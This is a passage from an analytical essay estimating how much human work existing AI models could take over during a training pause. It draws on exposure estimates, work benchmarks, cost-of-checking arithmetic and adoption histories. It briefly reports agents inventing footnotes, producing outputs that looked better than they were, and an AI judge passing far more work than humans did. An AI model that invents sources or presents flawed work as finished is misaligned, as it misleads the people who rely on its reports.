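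The formula can also overstate gains when AI greatly reduces the time a task takes. Say the paralegal's 10 hours of summarizing fall to 2. She can now finish her usual week's work in 32 hours, so her output per hour has risen by 25%. The formula gives a gain of about 50% because it assumes that she still spends a quarter of her time on summaries and that the firm has a use for five times as many. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, and an 80% cut in time is not small. If employers wanted the same mix of work as before, and every task had the average saving, the national gain would be roughly half of what Tamkin and McCrory report. They do warn about such bottlenecks. A home inspector, for example, may write reports faster with AI but still has to drive to the house.

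Other choices push the estimate down. The sample covers only conversations on Claude.ai, so it misses use by companies that have built a model into their own software. The estimate also leaves out gains from reorganizing firms, which have historically been the largest gains from new technology. Finally, it assumes that people never get better at using AI. In a pause they would have years to practice, and they would start with stronger models than those of 2025. The 1.8% is probably too high for people chatting with a 2025 model, but it could be too low for firms that reorganize their work around the models of late 2026.

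Raising workers' productivity is also different from replacing them. Tamkin and McCrory studied chats between people and Claude, and their figure measures the time those people saved. An insurer that has a model decide claims without human oversight would not appear in this sample.

### Why the national totals run from 12% to 57%

One of the highest estimates, from McKinsey, is that currently demonstrated technologies could in theory automate activities that take up 57% of US work hours. McKinsey's researchers divided about 800 occupations into about 2,000 activities, worked out which human capabilities each activity requires, and compared those with what machines can do. Nonphysical work that "agents" could do accounts for 44 percentage points of the total, and physical work that "robots" could do accounts for the other 13. McKinsey uses both terms to include machines that do not use AI.

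McKinsey includes technologies that have only worked in a laboratory. Turning one into a product could take years and might require training that a pause would forbid. The 44% is therefore a better guide than the 57% to what released models could take over, but it is still on the high side. McKinsey says its estimate is not a forecast of job losses and that adoption may take decades.

Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School worked with Accenture Research, part of the consulting firm Accenture, on an AI model that analyzed the tasks in every job category. They found that AI can automate or augment 41% of all work tasks, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet*, published in September 2026. The article does not define "automate" or "augment" or say how much of the 41% falls under each. The figure could include both a translator who asks a model for a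 first draft and a call center that has replaced its entire staff.

Three years earlier, Accenture had published an almost identical figure of 40%, which Daugherty (2023) presented in Fortune in *A.I. will potentially impact 40% of your working hours, according to Accenture*. Accenture's *A new era of generative AI for everyone* divides that 40% into 31% of hours with higher potential for automation and 9% with higher potential for augmentation. "Automation" meant that a model could transform the task with less human involvement, so even the 31% did not mean work without people. The older and newer figures probably measure different things, since the older one is a share of hours and the newer one is a share of tasks. If they measured the same thing, the newer one should be more than a single point higher, because models improved enormously between 2023 and 2026.

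Cognizant's *Why $4.5T in AI exposure is good news for human labor* (2026) does separate fully automatable tasks, at 10% of the total, from tasks that AI could assist with, at nearly 60%. Adding the two gives almost 70%, seven times the figure for full automation. Cognizant, McKinsey and Accenture all sell technology services and have an interest in persuading clients that AI will change a great deal of their work.

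A team from MIT, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and several other institutions got a much lower total than McKinsey. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI can technically perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion. The team matched more than 13,000 AI tools to the skills that 923 occupations require, and counted a skill as automatable if a language model can use existing tools to do the relevant tasks. The estimate leaves out robots. It also doesn't forecast how workers or employers will behave, though the project is separately building a simulation of 151 million workers.

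Chopra and colleagues call their index an upper bound because they assume that a skill AI has shown in one occupation will carry over to others. They also call it conservative because it counts tools that businesses already use and leaves out abilities that frontier models have shown only in tests. Both descriptions can be right, since the index may overstate what existing tools can do and understate what existing models could do with better tools, which companies could keep building during a pause.

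The paper contrasts the 11.7% with a "Surface Index" of 2.2%, which the abstract describes as visible AI adoption. The 2.2% is also an exposure estimate, limited to technology occupations because adoption is concentrated there. It does not measure how much of that work AI has taken over, so the difference between the two figures is not a measure of the work that AI can do but does not do yet.

Even if the low estimates are right, models could replace a lot of human work during a pause. A tenth of the work of 151 million people equals the full-time labor of about 15 million, but it is spread over many jobs, so automating it would not necessarily eliminate 15 million positions. We can't tell from a task list whether models can do even that tenth to an acceptable standard. Finding out requires giving them whole assignments and checking the results. The table shows whether each figure is probably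 too high or too low as an estimate of the work that existing models could take over from people.

| Source | Figure | What it measures | Likely error as an estimate of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou's ratings, as Anthropic applied them | 94% of computer and mathematical tasks | Tasks that a language model of early 2023 could make at least twice as fast, with half credit where it needs added software | Overstates, because faster work still needs a worker |
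| Anthropic's observed exposure | 33% of the same tasks | Tasks with enough work-related use of Claude, with half weight for assisted use | Understates, because it covers only present use of one company's model, though it includes some assisted work |
| Tamkin and McCrory | 1.8% a year in added labor productivity | Time saved if the whole economy adopted 2025 models over ten years | Does not measure replacement; probably overstates time saved in chats and omits reorganization |
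| Fuller and Accenture, in the Harvard Gazette | 41% of work tasks | Tasks that AI can automate or augment | Overstates by an unknown amount, because it includes assistance |
| McKinsey | 57% of work hours, 44% without robots | Activities that demonstrated technology could automate in theory | Overstates, because it includes laboratory technology and ignores cost |
| Cognizant | 10% of tasks | Tasks that AI could fully automate | Unclear; closest in definition to replacement, but from a company that sells AI services |
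| Chopra and colleagues | 11.7% of wages | Value of skills for which AI tools already exist | Could err either way: assumes skills transfer between jobs, but omits robots and tools that nobody has built yet |

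## What existing models complete when tested on real work, and at what cost

Three research groups have given models whole assignments and asked experienced people to judge the results. The best models completed 41% of a set of freelance projects, did at least as well as experts on 74% of a set of office assignments, and succeeded on about 70% of text tasks that take a person an hour and a half. The score was lowest on the freelance projects, which are the closest to work that people buy.

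### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built a test called the Remote Labor Index out of work that professionals had already done. Most of its 240 projects came from freelancers on the platform Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). One client wanted a new stone in the 3D model of an engagement ring, and another wanted a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company. The projects took the professionals an average of 29 hours and cost an average of $633, though half cost $200 or less.

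An AI agent (a model that can use software and work through many steps by itself) gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Those projects made up 1.2% of the total price of the set, so they were cheaper than average. Evaluators judged 46% of all the AI work poor and 36% incomplete, and 18% had problems like corrupted files. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

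The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. On November 10, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report. The Center for AI Safety says the top score is doubling every three months. It cannot keep doubling for long because the maximum is 100%.

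Better test conditions explain some of the rise. The first agents had an hour per project and little suitable software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized their drafts. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 4% even after the organizers extended the time limit and added software, so most of the later gain probably came from better models. A training pause in October 2025 would have prevented much of that gain. Shifting the pause by even a few months matters, since Fable 5.1, the version before the November leader, scored 17.9%.

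### Office assignments and text tasks

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the assignments, based on their own work. One assignment is to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Experts compare the model's version with a human professional's and say which is better, or call it a tie.

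*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro, the top model in February 2026, won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%. Patwardhan and colleagues also considered whether models could do the assignments faster and more cheaply than experts working alone, but they assumed a person would oversee the model.

The third test comes from MIT. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) selected tasks from O\*NET where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. They wrote about 12,000 examples of more than 6,000 such tasks and gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 meant that an answer was only just good enough for a manager to use without changes.

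Across all the models, old and new, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 50% were as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Frontier models did better than the average model, and their success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from 60% in the spring of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates by field ranged from 50% for legal tasks to 69% for installation and repair, though the test included only the written part of installation and repair work.

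Murray reports in *How will AI automation hit* that Mertens himself warns against reading these rates as the share of tasks that firms can or should automate today. The models received all the information they needed, while a firm may find that information hard to collect or may have no legal right to use it. A success rate also doesn't show which tasks a model will get right. The imaginary insurer in earlier sections could give 60,000 claims a year to a model because it knew which ones the model would decide correctly. If the model instead gets a random 60% of all claims right, the insurer cannot safely leave any of them to it.

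### Why the scores differ

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | Mertens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Projects that professionals had completed | Assignments that experts wrote | Examples of tasks in O\*NET |
| Usual time for a person | 29 hours on average | 7 hours on average | Mostly 1 to 10 hours |
| What the model produces | Often several files, such as 3D models, video or audio | Mostly reports, spreadsheets and other office files | A text of up to 700 words |
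| Standard of success | A client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's work | Experts prefer it to a professional's version or call it a tie | A manager would use it without changes |
| Best result | 41.3% (November 2026) | 74% (February 2026) | Over 70% on 1.5-hour tasks (third quarter of 2025) |

The kind of output probably explains a lot of the difference. Brand and Burnham note that the Remote Labor Index leans towards multimedia because evaluators must be able to see or hear the result, and models are weaker with images and sound than with text. Its scores may therefore understate how well models do work that consists mostly of writing.

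All three tests give models too much context. Someone has already defined the task and gathered the material, which is often a large part of office work. Brand and Burnham also looked at APEX-Agents, a test in banking, consulting and law where the necessary documents are mixed with files from unrelated projects. The top score was 30% in February 2026, although the tasks take people only about two hours. Its designers deliberately made the tasks hard for models, so the unrelated files do not explain the whole difference between its scores and those on GDPval.

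*How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, describes similar problems when a staff member gave agents three tasks from his own work in February. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article that still needed so much work after about forty comments that he would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas copied a finished article into the newsletter's publishing software but invented the footnotes. All three results looked better at first than they turned out to be, though newer models might do better on all three tasks.

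A customer may also accept work that would fail these tests. PYMNTS's *Digital Freelancers Find More Work and New Pressure on Pay* (2026) reports a September 2026 survey in which 57.5% of people who needed digital or creative work used AI to do it themselves and 19.1% paid someone. Some of those who used AI would never have hired anyone. But a shop owner who accepts a mediocre logo because it is almost free has still not hired a designer, even though the Remote Labor Index would count that logo as a failure.

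### Errors and the cost of checking

Small error rates can add up over a long job. Suppose deciding an insurance claim takes ten steps, the model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one mistake spoils the decision. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct decision is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

At 99% per step it would be 90%, and to get 99% of the decisions right the model would need about 99.9% per step.

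Independence is a strong assumption. A confusing claim may cause several mistakes at once, and a model can sometimes notice an early mistake and correct it. The MIT data fit the simple calculation badly. Mertens and colleagues describe the chance $P$ that an answer scores at least 7 with this curve, where $T$ is the number of minutes a person would need:

$$\ln\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right) = 1.02 - 0.27 \log_{10} T$$

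The curve gives a success rate of about 63% for a one-hour task and 57% for a ten-hour task. If the ten-hour task were a sequence of ten one-hour tasks with independent errors, the rate would be 1%. Success falls about four times as steeply with task length on METR's research and software tasks, so errors may accumulate more in programming than in most written work. On the Remote Labor Index, longer projects are no harder for models than short ones. For example, a skilled person can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but models still cannot do it.

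Short tasks also need checking. In the MIT study, frontier models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that a person could do in about five minutes or less, so somebody has to read the answers for most tasks.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on four quantities. Let $H$ be the cost of having a person do the job, $a$ the cost of the model's attempt, $k$ the cost of checking it, and $p$ the chance that it is good enough. If a person redoes every failure from scratch, the expected cost is $a + k + (1-p)H$. This is lower than $H$ only if

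$$a + k < pH$$

Suppose an employee takes an hour to process a claim, and a model that costs almost nothing to run gets 60% of claims right. If checking the model's work takes 20 minutes per claim, the average claim takes 44 minutes of staff time, because the employee must also redo the 40% the model gets wrong. If checking takes 36 minutes, the average is an hour and the firm saves no staff time.

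Checking work properly can be slow because bad work may look fine. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom. Its 3D model was untextured and misshapen, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the file. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge instead of people, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%.

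Freelancers already do some of this repair work. PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index* reports that clients had asked 36.6% of digital freelancers to fix or finish something AI had produced, and 28.7% to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. The survey included only 144 digital freelancers, so the percentages are rough.

### When automation is worth paying for

A task can be technically possible to automate but not worth automating. Mertens and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Svanberg and colleagues for this point, and acknowledge that their own success rates don't account for it. They add that the "last-mile" cost of fitting AI into a particular business could keep smaller firms from using it.

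In the claims example, how quickly a firm recovers the setup cost depends on how many claims it handles. Saving 16 minutes per claim is worth $8 if staff cost $30 an hour. An insurer with 100,000 claims a year would save $800,000 annually and could recover a setup cost of $200,000 in three months. A small firm with 500 claims a year would save $4,000 annually and need 50 years to recover the same cost.

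The cost of running a model can also matter, even when it does the work well. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. The model succeeded on 15.8% of projects, and the average project price was $633, so the expected value of an attempt was about $100. A client who spent the full allowance on every project would have lost money even before paying anyone to check the results.

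At Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3%, the expected value of an attempt rises to about $261. If its attempts also cost $150, that leaves $111 for checking. An attempt at a $200 project would still lose money, because its expected value is $83. These figures are pessimistic because a sensible client would send the model only the kinds of project it usually completes, and because $150 is a limit rather than the typical cost. But by the same arithmetic, a fall in the price of running a model could make more work worth automating even if the model never improved.

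### A sudden drop in the need for workers

Infante argues in *When Will AI Transform the Economy?* that employers could need human workers for a long time and then suddenly stop needing them. He imagines a firm that translates books. A human translator paid $60 an hour takes 300 hours to translate a book of 5,000 sentences, which costs the firm $18,000. Checking a perfect machine translation against the original takes 100 hours and costs $6,000. Each wrong sentence in a published book costs the firm $50 in lost business.

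The firm does better without the machine until it gets a little over 35% of sentences right. Above that, the firm saves money by having a person check and correct the machine's draft, and the savings grow steadily as accuracy rises. Eventually there are so few mistakes that finding them costs more than leaving them in.

The point where that happens follows from Infante's numbers if we assume that redoing a sentence costs as much as translating it in the first place. Let $e$ be the share of sentences the machine gets wrong. Publishing without a check is cheaper when

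$$250{,}000e < 6{,}000 + 18{,}000e$$

so when fewer than about 2.6% of sentences are wrong. At 50% accuracy a book needs 250 hours of human work, and at 97% it needs 109. At 98% it needs none.

Infante admits his model is a simplification. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which would make the drop less sudden, and people make mistakes too. Total employment might rise before the drop, because cheaper translations could lead publishers to order many more. As a real-world comparison, he cites Waymo, which had a car that could drive demonstration routes in 2010 but took about fifteen years to reach an error rate low enough to remove the human safety monitor.

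A training-only pause would hold the machine at 97%, but the translators could still lose their work if something else in the calculation changed. For example, if readers became more tolerant and each wrong sentence cost the firm $40 instead of $50, publishing the unchecked translation would cost $6,000, while checking and correcting it would cost $6,540. The firm would then stop employing translators.

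### What would have happened if progress had stopped in 2025

In 2025 two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, argued that existing methods could automate most white-collar work given enough data. Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed them on his podcast, replied that these methods would automate far less of it. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and responds to Patel's essay in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*.

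Patel thought large companies had changed so little because models did not learn on the job, not because managers were stodgy. He rated the models five out of ten on simple language tasks in his own work. A new employee might start at the same level and then improve. A model would pick up his taste in writing during a long session, but lose it when the session ended. He compared writing better instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong.

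Mowshowitz thought models stuck at the level of 2025 would still transform the economy, because people would supply them with examples and tools and rebuild work around what they could do. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, shared Patel's doubt that massive white-collar automation would happen without further progress. But he thought some fairly simple extra training would solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that models were often limited by something other than a lack of learning. In software, he said, they were more often confused or bad at working independently.

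Judging by the 2.5% score, Patel seems right about the models companies were selling in 2025. Douglas and Bricken could still be right, because they were talking about what existing methods could do with more data. Nobody has tested their claim separately, because developers also improved their methods and models as they improved their data.

The 2026 results weaken Patel's explanation. An agent in the Remote Labor Index starts each project with only the brief and the files, and it cannot learn from the previous client. Fable 5.2 still matched the professionals on 41% of projects, so that share of the projects does not require learning on the job. The index leaves out tutoring, project management and other work with clients or teams, where knowing the people involved matters most, so Patel may still be right about those jobs.

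They also disagreed about computer use. Douglas and Bricken expected that by the end of 2026 an AI told to do someone's taxes would find the receipts, email people for missing invoices and file the return. Patel gave even odds of that by 2028. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra leads the field in computer use. That is the company's own description, and a model could lead the field without being able to file a correct tax return unaided.

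Patel's low estimate for 2025 is a poor guide to a pause that begins now, because the models left in use can finish far more work. Existing tests may also underestimate what those models could do after several years. Employers often train a person for years before they recover their investment, and Mowshowitz expects that similar effort on a model would become worthwhile if progress stalled.

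## How long adoption takes

If training stopped, the spread of existing models would depend on the adoption lag, the time from when a technology can do a task to when people widely use it for that task. Doctors took up antibiotics quickly, while AT&T took most of a century to replace its telephone operators. It is not obvious which case AI will resemble, since recent survey estimates of the share of businesses using it range from 25% to 86%.

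### Replacing telephone operators

Almon Strowger invented a machine for connecting telephone calls in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied the company's records to find out why this took so long. The delay is surprising because AT&T had plenty of capital and capable managers, and it made its own equipment.

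Part of the delay was technical. In trials in the early 1900s, the machines saved little money and gave no better service than operators. By 1917 they could match operators on speed and accuracy, and AT&T began to recommend them for large cities. Its engineers expected them to cut the number of operators needed there by 70 to 80%.

But besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped callers who were having trouble. To replace them, AT&T needed new handsets, telephone numbers and directories, and sometimes new buildings. Callers in big cities were used to asking for an exchange by name, and they couldn't dial a name until the company added letters to the dial.

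The machines also paid off much sooner in cities than in small towns. Among $n$ subscribers there are $n(n-1)/2$ possible connections, so an area with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. Connecting calls by hand became harder and more expensive as a city grew, but a few operators could serve a small town. Dial service covered 32% of AT&T's network by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the rest took almost four more decades.

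The telephone industry had nearly 190,000 operators in 1930. The news site Semafor reports that there were 340,000 switchboard operators in the 1950s. The two counts may not cover the same workers, but demand for calls seems to have grown fast enough to keep people in these jobs long after machines could do them.

Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the later spread of dial service to better equipment and growing towns. If engineers had stopped improving the equipment in 1919, many small exchanges might have kept their operators even longer. A training pause could similarly protect jobs that companies can only just automate profitably with current models, unless they find other ways to make those models cheaper or more useful.

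Some technologies are adopted faster than others. Farmers adopted hybrid corn quickly wherever it suited local conditions, because they could grow it much as they had grown other corn. Factories adopted electricity more slowly. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that technologies with many uses may have little effect on output until firms make other changes to go with them. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they also rearranged the machines.

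### Why firms delay

Most of AT&T's difficulties have an equivalent in AI. *Immer mehr Firmen nutzen KI* (2026), an article on the Austrian news site Kosmo, reports that Germany's statistics office asked firms that had considered AI why they did not use it. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that they did not know enough about it.

Adoption can take longer when a business has to reorganize work around the new technology. A bank can add AI fraud detection to its payment system without changing much else. A restaurant that buys a robot to carry plates still needs somebody to take orders, clear tables and bring the bill, and has to organize those tasks around the robot. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that a task is harder to automate the more it interacts with other tasks. An insurer's claims department could therefore take longer to automate than an AI's success rate on individual claims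 suggests.

**Complementary investment.** Shops that adopted barcode scanners in the 1970s also needed inventory software, trained staff, and suppliers who printed barcodes on their packaging. In the German survey, 47% of the firms said AI was incompatible with their existing equipment or software, and 36% said it cost too much. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) found small firms also lack finance and specialised skills, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026).

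**Data access.** A model cannot decide a claim if half the file is on paper or in a system it cannot read. Of the German firms, 41% had problems with the availability or quality of their data, and 61% were worried about privacy and data protection, which can stop a firm from using data it already has.

**Liability.** Someone has to be responsible for a model's mistakes, and 60% of the German firms were unsure of the legal consequences of using AI. American doctors face malpractice suits and professional discipline. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that most doctors use AI, but often for chores like transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

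A regulator may have to approve changes that seem to have little to do with the technology. Automatic telephone exchanges changed AT&T's costs by replacing wages with spending on equipment, but the company could not change its prices without permission.

**Resistance from staff and customers.** Local telephone managers doubted that automatic switching machines would be reliable or save money. Some customers were upset at having to dial their own calls. The operators' union argued against AT&T's executives before Congress, and operators had good reason to object. Feigenbaum and Gross found in *Answering the Call of Automation* that operators were more likely than others to be in lower-paying work, or not working, a decade later. Young women who entered the labor market after the change mostly found other jobs.

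**Firms may wait for better models.** Suppose a firm would have to spend $1 million to connect a model to its records, and would then save $400,000 a year. It would recover its money in two and a half years. If its managers expect a new model to make the work obsolete after one year, they wait, because the firm would lose $600,000. A training-only pause removes this reason for delay but leaves the other six.

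Some firms wait because current models cannot do what they need, and a pause would keep those firms waiting. It would speed up adoption only among firms that could already use a model profitably but fear buying too early. There may not be many of them. Waiting for a better model is not among the reasons Kosmo lists, although a survey of firms that have decided against AI could easily miss firms that are postponing it.

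### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses of all sizes every two weeks. In the two weeks to October 4, 2026, 24.6% of employers used AI in some part of their business, up from 17.3% in mid-November 2025, according to the consultancy Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

AI adoption has grown slightly faster than businesses expected. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20 to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. Firms had also predicted their own adoption fairly well in early 2025, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026).

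Comparisons with earlier years are harder. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out uses like drafting emails. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes to that question in September 2025. By February, about 30% said yes to the broader question that replaced it, and much of the increase probably came from the wording. In October 2026, an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. The first two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so this change seems to have had little effect.

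Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. By October 2026, an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. This is one reason that surveys of workers give higher figures than surveys of firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Workers also use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of workers were using generative AI for work in November 2025.

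Other estimates are higher. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of nearly 6,000 senior executives surveyed in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia said their firms actively used AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but that figure seems to come from customers of Ramp, a business payments company, who may be keener on software than most. Goldman Sachs found that 86% of surveyed graduates of its small-business training programme used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), but these graduates are not typical small-business owners.

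| Source | Date | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census data | October 2026 | The firm used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% of US firms |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | November 2025 to January 2026 | Use in a business function, with firms weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Allen | November 2025 | The worker uses generative AI for work | 41% of US workers |
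| FRED Blog | September 2026 | The firm paid for an AI product or service | More than 50% of firms |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Published February 2026 | An executive says the firm actively uses AI | 69% of firms in four countries |
| The Tribune | August 2026 | The owner, a graduate of Goldman Sachs's programme, uses AI | 86% of those surveyed |

Adoption is rising quickly in some other countries too. In Germany, 37% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier. Across the OECD, 20% of such firms used it in 2025, as did 52% of firms with at least 250 employees.

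### The adoption curve

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts adopt them. An S-shaped curve describes this pattern:

$$A(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(a-m)}}$$

Here $A$ is the share of possible users who have adopted the technology for a task, and $a$ is the number of years since the technology became able to do that task. The midpoint $m$ is the year when adoption reaches half, and $k$ sets the speed of adoption.

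For example, if $m$ is 10 years and $k$ is $\ln(81)/20$, or about 0.22, adoption is 10% at the start, 25% after 5 years, 50% after 10 and 90% after 20. If a training pause began after 5 years, three quarters of possible users would still be without the technology, and two thirds of those would adopt it over the next ten years if nothing else changed.

Each task has its own adoption curve. A pause prevents new curves from starting, or at least makes them rarer, but adoption continues for tasks that models can already do.

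Two observations are enough to calculate a rough value of $k$. The table gives these values for AT&T, the Census figures, and an OECD projection that about 45% of firms will use AI by 2030, which the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports in *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026).

| Case | Observations | Speed $k$ | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | Chosen | 0.22 | 20 |
| Dial service at AT&T | 32% in 1930, 60% in 1940 | 0.12 | 38 |
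| Firms using AI in the OECD | 20.3% in 2025, about 45% projected for 2030 | 0.23 | 19 |
| US firms using AI | 17.3% in November 2025, 24.6% in October 2026 | 0.50 | 9 |

These estimates are crude. The American one uses less than a year of data, from a period when models were improving fast. The curve also assumes that every firm eventually adopts AI, but firms with no use for today's models would not do so during a pause. Even so, if American firms kept adopting AI at the past year's pace, half of them would be using it by around the end of 2028.

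### Trying a tool and depending on it

A firm may use AI without being close to replacing anyone with it, so the share of firms that use AI can be far higher than the share of suitable work that AI has taken over. The second share is the one that matters for people's influence. The imaginary insurer would count as a user in the Census survey from the first week its model decided a claim, but after a year the model would be deciding only 10,000 of the 60,000 claims it could handle.

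Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish availability from use in their guide. A developer can release a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but availability is a poor measure of how many of them use it, for how long, or for what. Before GPT-5 began choosing "thinking" models automatically, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but by Narayanan and Kapoor's account it had only about 200 million a year later, because the first wave included people who were merely curious.

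Most business use still looks shallow. In the Census working paper, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Among the AI users in Goldman Sachs's survey, only 18% had fully integrated it into their core operations. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), 18% used AI agents, and 73% spent either nothing on AI or less than $100 a month. Most of these businesses could probably cancel their subscriptions without much trouble.

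Job losses are a poor sign of dependence, because a firm can give work to AI without dismissing anyone. In the Census paper, only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment. But PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026) reports that 26% of firms had skipped a full-time hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid someone off because of AI. Skipped hires were roughly four times as common as layoffs. A business that grows for five years without hiring or laying off bookkeepers may still find it hard to go back to human bookkeeping.

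*How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (Texas Border Business, 2026) reports that 78% of the AI-using small firms surveyed by the US Chamber of Commerce thought limits on access would slow their growth. The Chamber is a business lobby that campaigns against regulation, and it is easy to tell a pollster that a restriction would hurt. A better test of how much firms depend on AI would be what they do when a service fails for a week, and whether anyone still knows how to do the work without it.

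### More code but few more releases

Even heavy use of AI may not increase a firm's output much if people have to do the next step in the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to such tools.

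Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before. They made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes), worked on 50% more projects, and put out only 30% more releases (finished versions that people can install).

Someone still has to review the code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one can stand in for the other, and at 0 they would be useful only in fixed proportions. A simplified version of their model gives AI's output $X$ and human effort $H$ equal weight in producing finished work $Y$:

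$$Y = \left(\frac{X^{-3} + H^{-3}}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If $X$ and $H$ both start at 1 and people work no harder, doubling $X$ raises finished work by 21%. Multiplying $X$ by ten raises it by 26%, and any further increase in $X$ adds at most a fraction of a percentage point.

People also have to start using software after it is finished. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found a moderate increase in new apps. But the total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need more time to discover them. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cautions that the recent surge in public coding activity does not show how much the supply of usable software has grown.

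The study is observational, so developers may have adopted AI just before they would have become busier anyway, though the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI could help most. Still, software is the most advanced use of generative AI, and if people are a bottleneck there, they are probably a bottleneck in other office work too.

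Firms could still work on that bottleneck during a training pause. They could hire more reviewers, or let an existing model approve code without a person reading it. The second option would be quicker and cheaper, but it would leave people with less control over what the firm releases.

### An AI that deploys itself

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly even if models keep improving fast. They argue that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made quick, while regulation or other outside constraints keep the slow parts slow. Sometimes faster work brings little advantage because rivals speed up too, as when both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents. On this view, the pace of adoption depends little on model improvements, so a halt to training would do little to slow it.

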